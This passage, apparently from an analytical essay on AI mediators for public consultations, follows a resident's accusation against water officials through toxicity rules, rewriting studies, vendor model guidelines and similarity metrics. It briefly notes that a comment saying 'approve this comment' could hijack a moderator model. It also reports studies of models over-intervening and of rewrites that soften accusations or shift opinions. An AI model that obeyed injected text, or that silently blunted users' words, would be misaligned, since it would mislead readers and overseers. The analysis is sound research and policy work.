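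The exceptions probably don't cover the resident, though they seem to at first. The resident is criticising an act, not an idea. "Pushing back against abuse" most likely means answering an abusive comment, because it looks like a description of counter speech, which the annotators labelled separately. Models might differ on whether the phrase also covers a parent confronting officials over poisoned water. If no exception applies, the comment counts as abusive because "liars and cowards" demeans the people it addresses. Including professions adds to the problem, since "the inspectors covered this up" could count as an attack on a profession.

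Adding "or conduct" to the exception, so that it reads "criticism of ideas or conduct", would clearly protect the accusation. The model would then only have to decide about the insults.

Other questions in the same appendix draw the line in different places. For Wikipedia's discussion pages, Yue and Vance exempt "firm but civil language" from the definition of a personal attack, which would protect the resident's comment only if it were rewritten politely. Their question about hate speech covers only attacks based on characteristics such as race or religion, so it would clearly allow the comment about the water, but it would also allow a threat to burn the officials' cars.

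Perspective and the Civic Health Project both use definitions that depend on how readers react. A rule for a mediator should instead describe the comment itself, because the readers in a consultation include the people the comment accuses.

### A procedure in five steps

A designer can avoid some of these problems by having the model answer several narrow questions before it gives a verdict. For the water consultation, the instructions could read:

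1. Read the comment with its thread. State in one sentence what it alleges, whom it accuses, and in what role they acted.
2. Check whether it concerns something they did or failed to do, and whether it points to anything that other people could check. Don't decide whether the accusation is true.
3. Check whether it threatens anyone, gives out private details, treats people as less than human, or attacks them for who they are. Don't allow any of this, however serious the accusation and however polite the wording.
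4. Take out the insults and see whether an accusation remains, either in the comment or in the thread. If one does, the insults don't make the comment a violation.
5. List what you couldn't establish. Don't hold doubts about the facts against the writer. If you aren't sure whether something is a threat, send it to a human moderator.

Like the German courts, the model starts with what the comment means. If it started by looking for violations, it would judge "liars and cowards" without weighing the accusation behind the words. The model also writes the accusation down first, so if the comment later fails because of a threat, the moderator still has a record that someone accused the officials of approving harmful water, and somebody can look into it.

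The model needs information about the target's role because some conduct is private. An accusation that the same official cheats on a spouse also describes conduct that others could perhaps check, but cheating has nothing to do with approving water.

The bar for grounds is deliberately low. The resident's comment meets it without explaining how they know what the officials knew, because signing an approval leaves a document, and someone can find out which test results the officials had on the day they signed. First-hand experience should count too. "My daughter has been ill since March and the clinic blamed the water" gives other people something to check, even without a lab report.

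The check for dehumanising language needs examples, or a model may flag every animal name. "You rats" is an ordinary insult for people who betray others, whereas "vermin like you should be put down" treats people as animals to kill. The check for attacks on identity needs a list, which could reasonably start with race, religion, sex, sexuality, disability and nationality. Meta's reviewers had to remove statements about a group unless the author had clearly qualified them. If the consultation applied that default to every kind of group, "the managers at the water authority lied to us" could fail because it doesn't say "some managers".

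Taking out the insults resembles Rossini's test for incivility, except that taking out "liars" should still leave a claim such as "you told us something false". A site that doesn't want words like "cowards" can still have a separate rule against insults, as long as that rule isn't used to decide how to handle the accusation.

The instruction about factual doubts contains a value judgement. It will let some unfair accusations stand, and the officials may reasonably object to that. The opposite default would make residents prove their accusations before posting them.

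### Four versions of the comment

Small changes to the water comment show how the procedure works. One version keeps the insults and drops the accusation: "You are liars and cowards." Another is polite but intolerant: "With respect, officials who were born abroad should not be making decisions about our water." A third keeps the accusation and adds a threat: "You knew the water was poisoning our kids and you signed it off anyway. I know where you park, and I'm going to hurt you."

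The verdicts below come from reading the definitions closely, and a model might apply them differently.

| Comment | Perspective's definition | Civic Health Project's definition | Yue and Vance's abuse question | Five-step procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Toxic | Toxic if it polarises | Probably abusive | Allowed |
| Insults only | Toxic | Toxic if it polarises | Abusive | Depends on the thread |
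| Polite exclusion | Toxic if it seems disrespectful | Probably toxic | Abusive | Not allowed |
| Accusation with threat | Toxic | Unclear, as the violence isn't partisan | Abusive | Not allowed |

The abuse question is reasonable, since each comment does attack or demean someone. But it probably gives the same yes-or-no answer for all four, which would leave the operator unable to tell the resident from the person making the threat.

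In the original comment, the resident accuses officials, in their official role, of approving water that they knew was harmful. Records could provide evidence for or against this. The comment contains no threat and nothing about who the officials are, and removing the insults would leave the accusation intact. The model can't establish whether the officials knew, or who signed, so it should record those points as unverified, not false.

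A comment that contains only insults makes no specific accusation, so the mediator has to judge it by the thread it appears in. If it replies to a notice in which the authority calls the water safe, "liars" plausibly means that the notice is false. If the same words appear under an announcement of holiday opening hours, they don't refer to anything and are only insults. One drawback of considering context is that residents who compare the two cases will see identical comments get different verdicts, and the site will have to explain why.

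The **polite exclusion** objects to where the officials were born and doesn't accuse them of doing anything. It fails the identity check even though it contains no rude words. Adding a real accusation wouldn't make the sentence pass, though the writer could post the accusation separately. A comment can mention someone's origin without attacking it. "The authority hired an engineer whose foreign licence isn't valid here" is about a qualification, and could be checked against a licensing register.

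The version with a threat fails, even though its accusation is as legitimate as the original's. Less explicit wording is harder to judge. "You'll pay for this" could refer to an election, a lawsuit or an assault, and the model should pass it to a person unless the thread shows which is meant. "I hope they make you drink it" is a bitter wish, and the model should not treat it as a threat.

### When people dispute the wrong itself

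The procedure leaves open whether the officials did anything wrong. Sometimes people agree on the facts but disagree about that, and no lab result can settle the disagreement. Suppose an inquiry finds that the officials knew about a contaminant and kept the supply on because cutting it off would have closed the hospital. One resident writes, "You poisoned our kids and called it a trade-off." Another replies, "You would have let patients die so that you could feel clean."

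A mediator that kept only the accusations it judged sound would protect a technician from a false charge and stop people from repeating a claim long after an inquiry had refuted it, but it would be taking sides. In the hospital case, it would have to decide how much risk to children is acceptable to keep a hospital open. Even in a purely factual dispute, it would depend on published sources, and until an inquiry reports, most of those may come from the water authority.

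Requiring only stated grounds avoids that, but it rewards people who invent them. Someone who makes up a lab report passes, while a father who knows only that his son is ill might not, unless the rule counts his experience. Language models also make it easy to write a convincing fake report. A fake can at least be exposed, because it carries a date and the name of a lab that can deny writing it, but the accusation may have done its damage by then. It seems fair to ask for more when a comment names a junior employee than when it accuses the head of the authority, who has a press office to answer it.

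Applying one standard to all sides means that the officials' defenders must meet the same test as their critics. The mediator can still treat their comments differently under that test, for instance if the resident cites a document and the defender only says that critics are hysterical. The usual objection is that a single standard creates false balance by making a well-documented accusation and an empty denial look equally good, but this confuses the test with its results. False balance appears when the mediator tries to even out the results, such as by attaching "others disagree" to every accusation. The common standard should concern conduct and grounds, because an equal demand for courtesy falls mostly on people with complaints, as the Southborough case showed.

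A site can decide whether a comment may stand by requiring stated grounds and applying one standard to everyone. Both hospital comments pass, because each accuses someone of a choice and describes its consequences. Judging truth plays a smaller role. The mediator has to get the facts right when it writes in its own voice, and a site can stop people from repeating a claim that an independent body has refuted. The rule should name the bodies that count as independent, and the water authority shouldn't be one of them.

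This approach takes a moral position on equal standing, and the site should state that position openly. Suppose somebody joins the argument about the hospital with "Roma kids were never going to amount to much anyway, so you made the right call." The comment defends the officials and discusses the same trade-off, but the procedure rejects it for treating some children as worth less because of their ethnicity.

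### What developers tell their models

A forum that builds on a commercial model also inherits the developer's views on contested questions, at least by default. The *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. In its October 2025 version, models should generally give context on moral questions such as euthanasia "without taking a stance". But they should clearly call fundamental human rights violations such as slavery or genocide wrong, and they should avoid "false neutrality" when there is no moral ambiguity. OpenAI concedes that its models may therefore stay neutral on things some people find morally wrong.

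The site's rule should explicitly separate the moral question in the water dispute from the factual one. Knowingly poisoning children is clearly wrong, but whether these officials did it is an open question. A model that treats the whole subject as "contested" might hedge about whether poisoning children is wrong, while treating it all as "clear" might lead the model to condemn innocent officials.

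OpenAI also wants models to give each viewpoint attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidential support. This works well for explaining settled science. But few people accept a new accusation of official misconduct at first, and if the evidence is in the officials' files, little of its support will be visible. A mediator that followed this advice to choose which comments to feature would favour the official account when people most needed to examine it.

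OpenAI ranks the instructions its models follow, putting its own rules first, then those of the developer who builds the product, then those of the user. A developer can override the default of objectivity. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has the model argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know this. If the water authority runs the consultation, it is the developer. The resident may not even be a user, because a moderation system can pass comments to the model as quoted text, which has no authority. This is a sensible security measure, since otherwise anyone could write "approve this comment" and have it approved. But it also gives the resident, who has the most to lose, no say in the model's instructions.

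OpenAI says it won't allow anyone, including developers, to use its models for "eroding participation in civic processes". A filter that kept critics out of a public consultation would seem to violate this rule. It is much less clear that a courtesy filter would, since the council could say the filter made more people feel welcome.

OpenAI's most relevant passage on changing people's words is about honesty. OpenAI says that by default a model shouldn't mislead users or third parties, including by deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding. Suppose a model turns the resident's accusation into "I have concerns about communication" and the site publishes this under the resident's name. Readers would get a false idea of what the resident said, which is hard to reconcile with the principle. But the principle is about honesty in general, and explicit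 instructions can override it, so a forum that wants rewrites to keep the accusation should say so in its own rule.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models plays a similar role. Anthropic uses it in training and gives it final authority over its other guidance, while admitting that Claude may not always live up to it. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger learntechmaury, quotes a passage saying that, on political topics, Claude should seem fair to people "across the political spectrum" and "err on the side of providing balanced information".

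That is reasonable guidance for a model answering a question about politics. It could go wrong if a mediator applied it to a resident's comment, because balancing the comment would mean adding a defence of the officials that the resident never wrote. A site can prevent this with one line in its policy saying that balance applies to what the mediator writes in its own voice, and that participants may be as one-sided as they like.

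Vendors also change these defaults. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes an August 2026 update to the Model Spec that clarifies how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". An unproven accusation looks a lot like an unsupported premise, so a model that has learned to correct such premises might try to correct the resident. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic likewise expects its constitution to evolve. If a forum relies on a vendor's defaults, its treatment of accusations could change without anyone at the forum deciding that it should.

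### Precise rules and judgement

OpenAI and Anthropic rely on rules to different degrees. OpenAI writes out many defaults because it thinks a model working everything out from broad principles would be less predictable. Anthropic also adds specific guidelines, but says its central aim is for Claude to show "skill, judgment, nuance, and sensitivity". A forum has to decide how much to rely on rules too, on a smaller scale.

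Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues that whether a moderation decision has a right answer depends on the case. Most research on language models as moderators assumes that right answers exist, because it measures accuracy, the share of decisions the models get right. But of the 43 free-speech cases Huang counts in the US Supreme Court over the twenty years to June 2024, 26 had dissenting opinions and seven split the judges five to four. If judges can't agree after months of thought, the "correct" answer for a moderator is often just the answer chosen by whoever labelled the data.

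Huang's alternative is legitimacy, meaning whether people have good reason to accept the moderator's power over them. In easy cases, legitimacy still requires decisions to be accurate, fast and transparent. In hard cases, Huang thinks it depends on the reasons the moderator gives and on whether the people affected can take part, for example by adding information or appealing.

According to Huang, a case can be hard because:

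- the facts or the context are unclear
- the rule is vague
- several rules apply and pull in different directions
- following the rule's wording would defeat its purpose or violate a higher principle

Huang's example of a rule defeating its purpose is the Oversight Board's "cowardly bot" case.

Better drafting can make some hard cases easy. The water comment is hard to judge under a ban on "disrespectful" comments, because people will argue about the word, but easy under a rule that allows criticism of official conduct even when it contains insults. A site that wants both to protect staff and to hear accusations can say which aim takes priority when they conflict. University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* includes a similar complaint about Anthropic, that the ranking among its guidelines is unclear.

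But even a carefully drafted rule can't tell a model what "you'll pay for this" meant. Precision can also backfire, as it did with "cowardly", and adding an exception for every bad result eventually makes the rule too long to work well. Huang cites a study in which a model classified comments less accurately once its prompt contained several policies.

It makes sense for the rule to be precise about things that a comment's text usually reveals, such as a home address, an explicit threat or an attack on someone's ethnicity. Whether a comment has replaced an accusation with insults depends much more on the thread, so the model needs some discretion there. It should have to write down the accusation it found before it decides.

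Huang would have language models sort easy cases from hard ones and send the hard ones to experts. One suggested method is to ask the model the same question several times and treat inconsistent answers as a sign of difficulty, but this misses mistakes that the model makes consistently. When Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku 5.5 label about 60,000 comments again in a later batch, only 2.4% of its verdicts changed. Yet in the full collection it flagged 18.8% of the comments that the crowd considered non-toxic. Repeated questioning would class most of those errors as easy cases. Huang also suggests comparing the model's verdict with a human moderator's, which would catch more of them but requires a person to read the comments.

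Huang also thinks models can help explain decisions, including those people have already made. The evidence Huang reviews suggests that readers find these explanations convincing, which is useful but also risky. A model given the verdict "remove" can produce a fluent justification whether or not it resembles the moderator's actual reason. If it doesn't, the resident would be appealing against an argument nobody had relied on. If a moderator removes the comment, the explanation should start from the moderator's own note, however short.

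Legitimacy can't replace accuracy in every hard case, either. Whether the officials knew about the contamination is hard to establish, but it has a true answer, and a careful explanation is little comfort to a resident whose accurate warning disappears. Huang recognises part of this problem, noting that a system that is right 99.99% of the time would still be worrying if most of its mistakes fell on one minority. In a consultation, the main concern is that mistakes will fall mostly on the people who bring complaints.

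Huang suggests using models to gather users' views on the rules themselves, and a consultation site could do this without much technology. Before going live, it could publish its draft rule with the four versions of the water comment and ask residents and staff which versions should be allowed. If they disagree about a version, the site should either rewrite the rule or send similar comments to a human moderator.

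## Responding to a harsh comment: leaving it, suggesting new wording or removing it

If the site's rule allows the water comment, the mediator can leave it alone, ask the resident for more detail or suggest gentler wording. Some systems could publish the gentler wording without the resident's approval. If a comment breaks the rule, the site still has to decide whether to remove all of it or only part. The table orders the options by how much they take from the speaker.

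| Response | What the speaker loses | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the comment | Nothing | It criticises conduct and contains no threat, private details or attack on identity |
| Ask for grounds | A little time | It blames someone but gives others nothing to check |
| Suggest wording | Some time, and perhaps part of the accusation | The author wants help, or insults are burying the point |
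| Rewrite without consent | Control over their own words | Only to mask private details, with a visible mark |
| Remove | The whole comment | It contains a threat, dehumanises someone or attacks their identity |

The original water comment belongs in the top row. A request for grounds suits a comment like "The whole department are cowards", which may have a real complaint behind it. The mediator should send the request privately and keep the comment up while it waits for a reply, because a public "How do you know?" under a complaint looks like doubt. It should also ask the officials' defenders for grounds, because a claim like "The staff did everything they could" is just as hard to check.

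The order of the bottom two rows is debatable. Rewriting a comment usually preserves more of the resident's message than deleting it. Unlike deletion, though, a quiet rewrite by the site makes the resident appear to have said something they didn't. Replacing a technician's home address with "address removed" avoids this problem because readers can see what the site did.

Removing a comment doesn't have to keep its criticism out of the discussion. If a resident accuses officials and threatens to hurt them, the mediator can return the text, name the threat as the reason, and invite the resident to post the accusation again without the threat. In Barnoy's study, users who blocked comments tended to justify this by naming a violation. An AI mediator should do at least that, and should leave a comment up if it can't name the violation.

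### How often to step in

Facilitators take part in a discussion to improve it, for example by asking a question, thanking a speaker or steering people back to the subject. *To Facilitate or not to Facilitate* (Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos, 2026) compared people's and language models' judgments about when this is necessary. Ten experts in computational social science and six open language models were given six-comment excerpts from forums, debates and other discussions, and judged whether a facilitator should encourage something good, discourage something bad or stay out.

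Most of the experts usually did not intervene. The models intervened far more, often to encourage people. In 36 excerpts, no human chose the answer that most of the models gave. Tsirmpas and colleagues examined the five most extreme cases and found people telling stories and exchanging views, with no sign of a quarrel. The experts considered these exchanges neutral, while the models apparently treated them as a chance to give praise.

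"Thank you for sharing your experience!" would be a terrible reply to a resident's story about a sick child. It would be even worse as a reply to an accusation of poisoning, because it treats a charge that the officials should answer as an expression of feeling.

The models also had to predict when a real facilitator was about to speak. OLMo 7B, a small model, predicted an intervention at almost every point, while Qwen 32B detected only about a tenth of the real ones. A classifier the researchers trained for the task was more balanced, but only 40% of the interventions it predicted took place. The people were more certain, and most of the models more accurate, about when to stay out than about when to intervene.

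These were open models of modest size, so the best current ones may do better. The experts also weren't professional facilitators. Even so, it seems wise to have the mediator stay silent by default and require it to give a specific reason before it intervenes.

### Filters and feedback in South Korea

Automated intervention seems to change what people write. Kernell and Noh (2026), in *The AI Referee*, analysed more than 39 million comments on Naver News, South Korea's largest online news source, from before and after two automated interventions against incivility. The share of uncivil comments fell after each one, regardless of how uncivil users had been before or how often they commented. The number of comments and commenters fell after the earlier intervention and rose after the later one, so filtering doesn't consistently raise or lower participation.

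Naver's filter, Cleanbot, originally hid comments that contained profanity, according to Lee's news report *Naver Uses AI to Analyze Sentence Context and Prevent Malicious Comments*. In June 2020 Naver upgraded it to judge the context of a sentence, so it could also hide insults that contained no profanity. The original filter and the upgrade are probably the two interventions that Kernell and Noh studied. Naver made the upgrade to hide more comments, but a filter that judges context could in principle also spare a legitimate complaint that contains a swear word.

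Kernell and Noh measured incivility with models trained to replicate the interventions. The share of comments that such a model flags can fall because people have become more civil, which is clearly good for a consultation. It can also fall because people have learned what the filter catches or have given up on making accusations, and neither of those is clearly good.

Naver has since gone much further. Asia Economy's *Naver to Block Comment Sections on News with Excessive Malicious Comments* (2026) reports that from 23 April 2026 the company disables comments on any article, including those about politics and elections, once the number of malicious comments passes a threshold. This punishes everyone for what some people wrote. It also lets anyone easily close a discussion by posting abuse until the system shuts the section down. The water authority's supporters could silence the resident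 this way without reporting the comment.

A much lighter intervention is to show people a score and let them decide whether to revise their comment. Shin and colleagues asked 421 Korean adults to respond to a contentious thread, then gave them either an AI sentiment score for their comment or general feedback. About 21% (87 people) revised their comments, and the score prompted more revisions than the general feedback did. In a follow-up, 348 people who didn't know about the feedback rated the revised comments as more positive. They also saw less conflict in discussions where people had revised comments after seeing a score.

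Nearly four in five participants left their comment as it was, so they evidently felt free to ignore the feedback. The use of a sentiment score is more worrying, because it measures how positive or negative a text is, and an accusation of poisoning children is negative however politely someone phrases it. The resident's easiest way to get a better score would be to accuse the officials of less. A revised comment that observers rate as more positive may have lost an insult or the entire charge.

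### What removal takes out of a discussion

Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2026), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, measured how deleting toxic comments changes a discussion as a whole. They took 5 million political tweets from a representative sample of US users and used a language model to turn each one into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where tweets with similar meanings lie close together. Then they deleted the tweets that Perspective scored as most toxic and calculated how much the average position and spread of the points changed.

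Deleting every tweet with a score above 0.8, about 3% of the total, changed the collection as much as deleting four of its 67 topics at random, which removed about 6% of the tweets. Deleting an equal number of random tweets had no effect. Insults, racism and Donald Trump were the topics that lost the largest shares of their tweets, and the police and the Black Lives Matter movement were also among the worst affected. Most of the change was a loss of variety, because the filter tended to delete unusual tweets.

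The measure is deliberately neutral about which content is worth keeping. Losing an abusive rant counts the same as losing an accusation, so a large distortion isn't necessarily bad. But an operator who deletes the most toxic comments should expect to lose more discussion of some subjects than others, and in a consultation about contaminated water, the contamination could easily be one of those subjects.

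Habibi and colleagues also tried replacing toxic tweets with politer versions written by GPT-4o-mini. The tweets' average toxicity fell from 0.71 to 0.26, and the collection changed less than when toxic tweets were removed. Rephrasing had only a small advantage over removal for the most toxic tweets, which often contained nothing but insults, and a limited one in topics where toxic language was common and closely tied to the subject. If people mostly discuss a grave wrong in furious terms, rephrasing may preserve less of what they say about it than it would on a milder subject.

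Some of their examples also show how much meaning a single comment can lose when it is reworded. One tweet called the Prophet Muhammad a rapist and a murderer, and the model changed this to say that he "has been described in various ways, including controversial ones". Few forums would want the original, but the same kind of edit would remove the accusation from "you are liars" when someone says it to officials.

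Another tweet proposed putting Barack Obama's supporters on an island together, and listed several minorities among them. The rewrite kept the proposal and gave the minorities more respectful names. Rewording an intolerant comment this way makes it harder to detect without making it less intolerant, so a mediator shouldn't offer to do it.

Habibi and colleagues suggest that platforms could replace posts in this way, though they accept that users may find it intrusive or manipulative and that it doesn't suit direct threats. Their results are good evidence that rephrasing preserves more of a discussion than deletion does, but much weaker evidence that a particular resident would recognise the rephrased comment as their own.

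### Suggestions that the author can refuse

In an early test of optional rewording in October 2022, Argyle, Bail and colleagues matched 1,574 Americans with people who disagreed with them about gun policy and had each pair chat online (*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, 2023). In some chats, GPT-3 occasionally intercepted one person's messages and suggested three alternatives, which restated the partner's point, acknowledged the partner's view as legitimate, or made the message more polite. The person could send one of them, edit it, or send the original.

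Participants accepted 1,798 of 2,742 suggestions. (A news release from BYU, where much of the team worked, mistakenly says they accepted all 2,742.) The chat partners of people who used the suggestions benefited most. They reported better conversations and were more willing to listen to their political opponents. The suggestions didn't systematically change anyone's views on guns.

The new messages contained more hedges, agreement and positive emotion than the ones they replaced. To check whether the content had survived, Argyle and colleagues sorted messages by topic and found the same mix of topics before and after. So a message about background checks was probably still about background checks, but the comparison doesn't show whether a message that blamed somebody still blamed them.

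The study's setting was also very different from the water dispute. Two strangers of equal standing disagreed about a policy, and neither had harmed the other's children. One of the study's examples of acknowledging a partner's view is "I can see you care a lot about this issue", which is reasonable advice for such strangers. A resident who wrote it to the officials would be conceding that they care, which is the point in dispute.

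t'Serstevens, Oschatz and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Civility on Online Social Networks with Large Language Models*, set a more demanding goal. Their experiment simulates social media debates to examine whether AI paraphrases can make people less uncivil while preserving substantive disagreement, and how the result affects both participants and onlookers. But even disagreement is easier to preserve than an accusation. "I don't agree with the decision to approve the water" disagrees clearly and accuses nobody of anything.

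*Helping or Hindering* (Park, Park and Jeong, 2026) compared rewording comments with blocking them on a working comment platform, while people were still writing. Rewording mainly affected the meaning and emotion of the comments, while blocking mainly affected how people judged the moderation. An operator who only surveys users about their experience could therefore miss how rewording changes the comments.

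Letting authors decline a suggested rewording may not make it safe. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. A language model then wrote another version based on each person's paragraph, bullet points or numerical rating, and the researchers asked the person to edit it until it reflected their opinion. People edited only 23% of the AI versions, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time.

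About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing how they were written. AI assistance made the writers seem 3.7 points less angry on a 100-point scale, but also 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions. It therefore didn't weaken what people said across the board, but someone whose child is ill would be unlikely to sound both surer and less upset.

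Writers generally disliked the idea of AI changing how their opinions and emotions came across, yet they accepted text that did so. Röttger and colleagues warned another group of writers about such changes before they edited and again before they chose a version. Neither the warnings nor instructing the model to preserve the writer's position made a reliable difference. A system trained to choose among drafts roughly halved the exaggeration of people's opinions, but writers liked those drafts less.

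Some of these people may have been right to accept the AI version, since about half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. In further experiments, readers found AI-assisted paragraphs slightly more persuasive and trusted their writers with more money. But when the AI had barely changed how the writer came across, its text was not significantly more persuasive. So it is hard for a mediator to promise the resident that a new version will both say the same thing and persuade more people.

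The participants wrote about proposals the researchers picked. People with more at stake might edit more carefully, but a site shouldn't rely on that. It can offer rewording only when the author asks for it, show the original beside the new version, and make "post as written" equally easy to choose. It also shouldn't hold the comment back while the author decides, because a resident who wants to be heard today may accept almost any rewording.

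### What rewriting changes

*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) examined how models change accounts of people's own lives. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 300 personal stories, ranging from transcribed oral histories to Reddit posts. When the prompt asked for an improved story with the same meaning, all three models changed the style in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%. Clauses in which somebody does or perceives something became less common, and so did words like "because". Abstract nouns such as "situation" became more common.

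An instruction to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone kept clauses about actions roughly as frequent as in the originals and prevented most of the increase in abstract nouns. But words like "because" still became rarer, and the instruction hardly reduced the loss of first-person pronouns.

The stories weren't accusations, and several of these effects are modest. But the effects matter here because an accusation needs somebody who acted and a harm that followed. If a father writes "My son got ill because you never tested the well," the mediator could suggest "My son's illness coincided with a difficult situation at the well," which is still sad but no longer accuses anybody.

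Other research is more reassuring about content. In studies covering more than 880,000 texts, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) found that language models kept the core content when they polished or rewrote a text. But they made styles more alike and reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21–50%. How reassuring this is depends on what counts as core. "A resident is angry that officials approved unsafe water" is a fair summary of the water comment, and a rewrite could preserve all of that but lose "you knew". Similar styles are also a problem, because officials could mistake fifty residents who sound alike for a template campaign.

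A rewrite can also shift the position an author expresses. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models human-written arguments and tweets on 13 contested topics. They told the models to turn the arguments into posts or improve the tweets while preserving the original voice and meaning. They then used classifiers to score each text's position from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and compared each rewrite's score with the original's.

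The models shifted the positions of texts in consistent directions, which were mostly the same for models from different companies. When Google's Gemma 3 12B improved tweets, it pulled them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, and the topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Polishing may make a text friendlier to its subject, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the models also tended to push texts against the death penalty.

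In their summary, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) say that the models changed the direction of people's posts, which readers could take to mean that supporters became opponents. But the main analysis left out any rewrite that switched sides, on the grounds that its author probably wouldn't post it. The result is about changes in how strongly a post supports or opposes something, which an author is likely to overlook.

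Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled what happens when people read one another's edited posts. In the simplest version, the AI moves every opinion *x* part of the way to a point *ν* that it treats as neutral:

$$f(x) = m\,x + (1-m)\,\nu$$

Each person's opinion is then a weighted average of the one they started with, which gets weight *λ*, and the edited opinions they read. Suppose everyone starts at 0.8 on whether the officials should answer for the approval, with *λ* = 0.2, *m* = 0.9 and *ν* = 0.5. The AI moves a single comment from 0.8 to 0.77. But readers adjust to what they see and write their next comments from the adjusted opinion, which the AI edits again. Opinions settle at the value *x\** that satisfies

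$$x^* = 0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times f(x^*)$$

This comes to about 0.71, so people's own opinions end up shifting almost three times as far as the AI moved that single comment. The numbers are invented for illustration, and this version of the model assumes that the AI edits everything anyone reads. If only a few residents accept suggestions, the effect will be smaller.

The same study suggests that a mediator can introduce bias even if it only adds explanations to comments and doesn't edit them. When the researchers recreated the "Explain this post" feature on X, its model, Grok, supported anti-abortion posts more often than posts in favour of abortion rights. They removed the feature's instructions one at a time and traced the imbalance to a single line about challenging mainstream narratives. A water authority could accidentally bias its consultation with a similarly harmless-sounding instruction.

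### The water comment, part by part

A mediator can protect an accusation more reliably if it knows the accusation's parts. The water comment says who acted, what they knew, what they did and what harm resulted. It also blames them and implies a demand. Two rewrites treat these parts very differently.

A careful rewrite changes as little as possible: "You knew the water was poisoning our kids and you signed it off anyway. You lied to us." An evasive one could read: "I understand that concerns were raised about the water before its approval. I hope communication with families can improve."

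| Part | Original | Careful rewrite | Evasive rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | "You" | "You" | Nobody |
| What they knew | The water was poisoning children | The same | Somebody had "concerns" |
| What they did | Signed it off | Signed it off | An approval took place |
| Harm | Poisoned children | Poisoned children | None |
| Blame | They went ahead "anyway" and are "liars and cowards" | They went ahead "anyway" and lied | None |
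| Demand | Implied: answer for this | Implied: answer for this | Communicate better |

The careful version drops the charge of cowardice, which suggests that the officials were too afraid to stop the approval. The resident may consider that charge the most important part of the comment. The new version also changes "liars", a judgment of the officials' character, into a claim about one thing they did. The resident should decide whether the new wording is acceptable.

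The evasive version changes "you knew" to "concerns were raised", which does more damage than deleting the claim would. The new phrase leaves out who raised the concerns and who heard them. It also makes the process sound fairly healthy, since somebody spoke up. Officials who *knew* that the water was poisoning children have no obvious excuse, but officials who had heard "concerns" may have considered them in good faith. The rewrite therefore begins to defend the officials in a comment that carries the resident's name.

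The rewrite also adds a demand that the resident didn't make, and the authority could meet it just by sending out a newsletter. If the mediator thinks the comment would be stronger with a demand, it can ask, "What do you want the officials to do?" The resident might want the supply shut off, a public inquiry or somebody's resignation.

Few models would make all these changes at once if told to preserve meaning. A series of small changes is more likely. "Poisoning" becomes "harming" and then "affecting", "you knew" becomes "you were aware of issues", and "you signed it off" becomes "the approval". Each edit looks like ordinary polishing, so a skimming author could accept them all.

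### Why a similarity score can miss the loss

Researchers often check rewrites with a semantic similarity score. A model turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, *a* and *b*:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The score is 1 if both point in the same direction. The rewritten tweets in Habibi and colleagues' study averaged 0.97. In van Nuenen's study, the rewrites averaged 0.84 to 0.90 depending on the model, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of stories. Both studies treat these scores as evidence that the rewrites largely preserved the content.

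A simplified calculation shows how much a high score can hide. Suppose that each embedding has one component for what the texts share, such as the water, the approval and the families, and another for everything that differs between them. Let the differing components be equally long, and at right angles to the shared component and to each other. If they make up a share *s* of each embedding's squared length, then

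$$\cos(a,b) = 1 - s$$

A score of 0.97 means that *s* is 3%. If the words about who knew and who signed account for only 3% of the original's embedding, a rewrite can replace them completely and still score 0.97. Real embeddings don't divide this neatly, but the evasive version will generally score high on overall similarity because it is about the same water and the same approval.

Habibi and colleagues decided against using cosine similarity to measure the effects of removal, partly because elements common to many texts strongly shape the geometry of embeddings. That objection also weakens cosine similarity as evidence that their rewrites kept the message.

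Averaging the scores makes the problem worse because it hides the low ones. If 95 rewrites score 0.99 and five score 0.60, the average is still 0.97, and those five could be rewrites of the most serious accusations on the site.

Other automatic checks have gaps too. The evasive rewrite would pass a comparison of topics like the one in the gun-control study, because it is still about water safety. A scale from "against" to "in favour" might detect that the comment had become milder, but it reduces the comment to one number, so a rewrite that dropped "you knew" and added "this is a disgrace" could score the same as the original.

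Comparing the parts of the two versions is safer. A model lists who acted, what they knew, what they did, the harm, the blame and the demand in the original. A separate call to the model, without access to the original, then makes the same list from the rewrite. The calls are separate because a model that has read "you signed it off" may assume that "the approval" means the same thing. If the rewrite drops, weakens or adds a part, the mediator can discard the rewrite or tell the author what changed, for example, "This version no longer says that the officials knew."

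Such a notice might work better than the warnings that Röttger and colleagues tested, which described what AI tends to do rather than what it had done to a particular paragraph. That is a guess. The comparison can also go wrong if the model misreads the original. When the lists don't match and the author hasn't replied, the site should publish what the author wrote.

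## Drafting a group statement without losing the grievance

A resident who dislikes a suggested rewording can refuse it and post the original. But a group statement represents several people, so none of them can restore a missing accusation alone. Whether the statement includes an accusation depends on which drafts the mediator writes and how it chooses among them.

### How the Habermas Machine works

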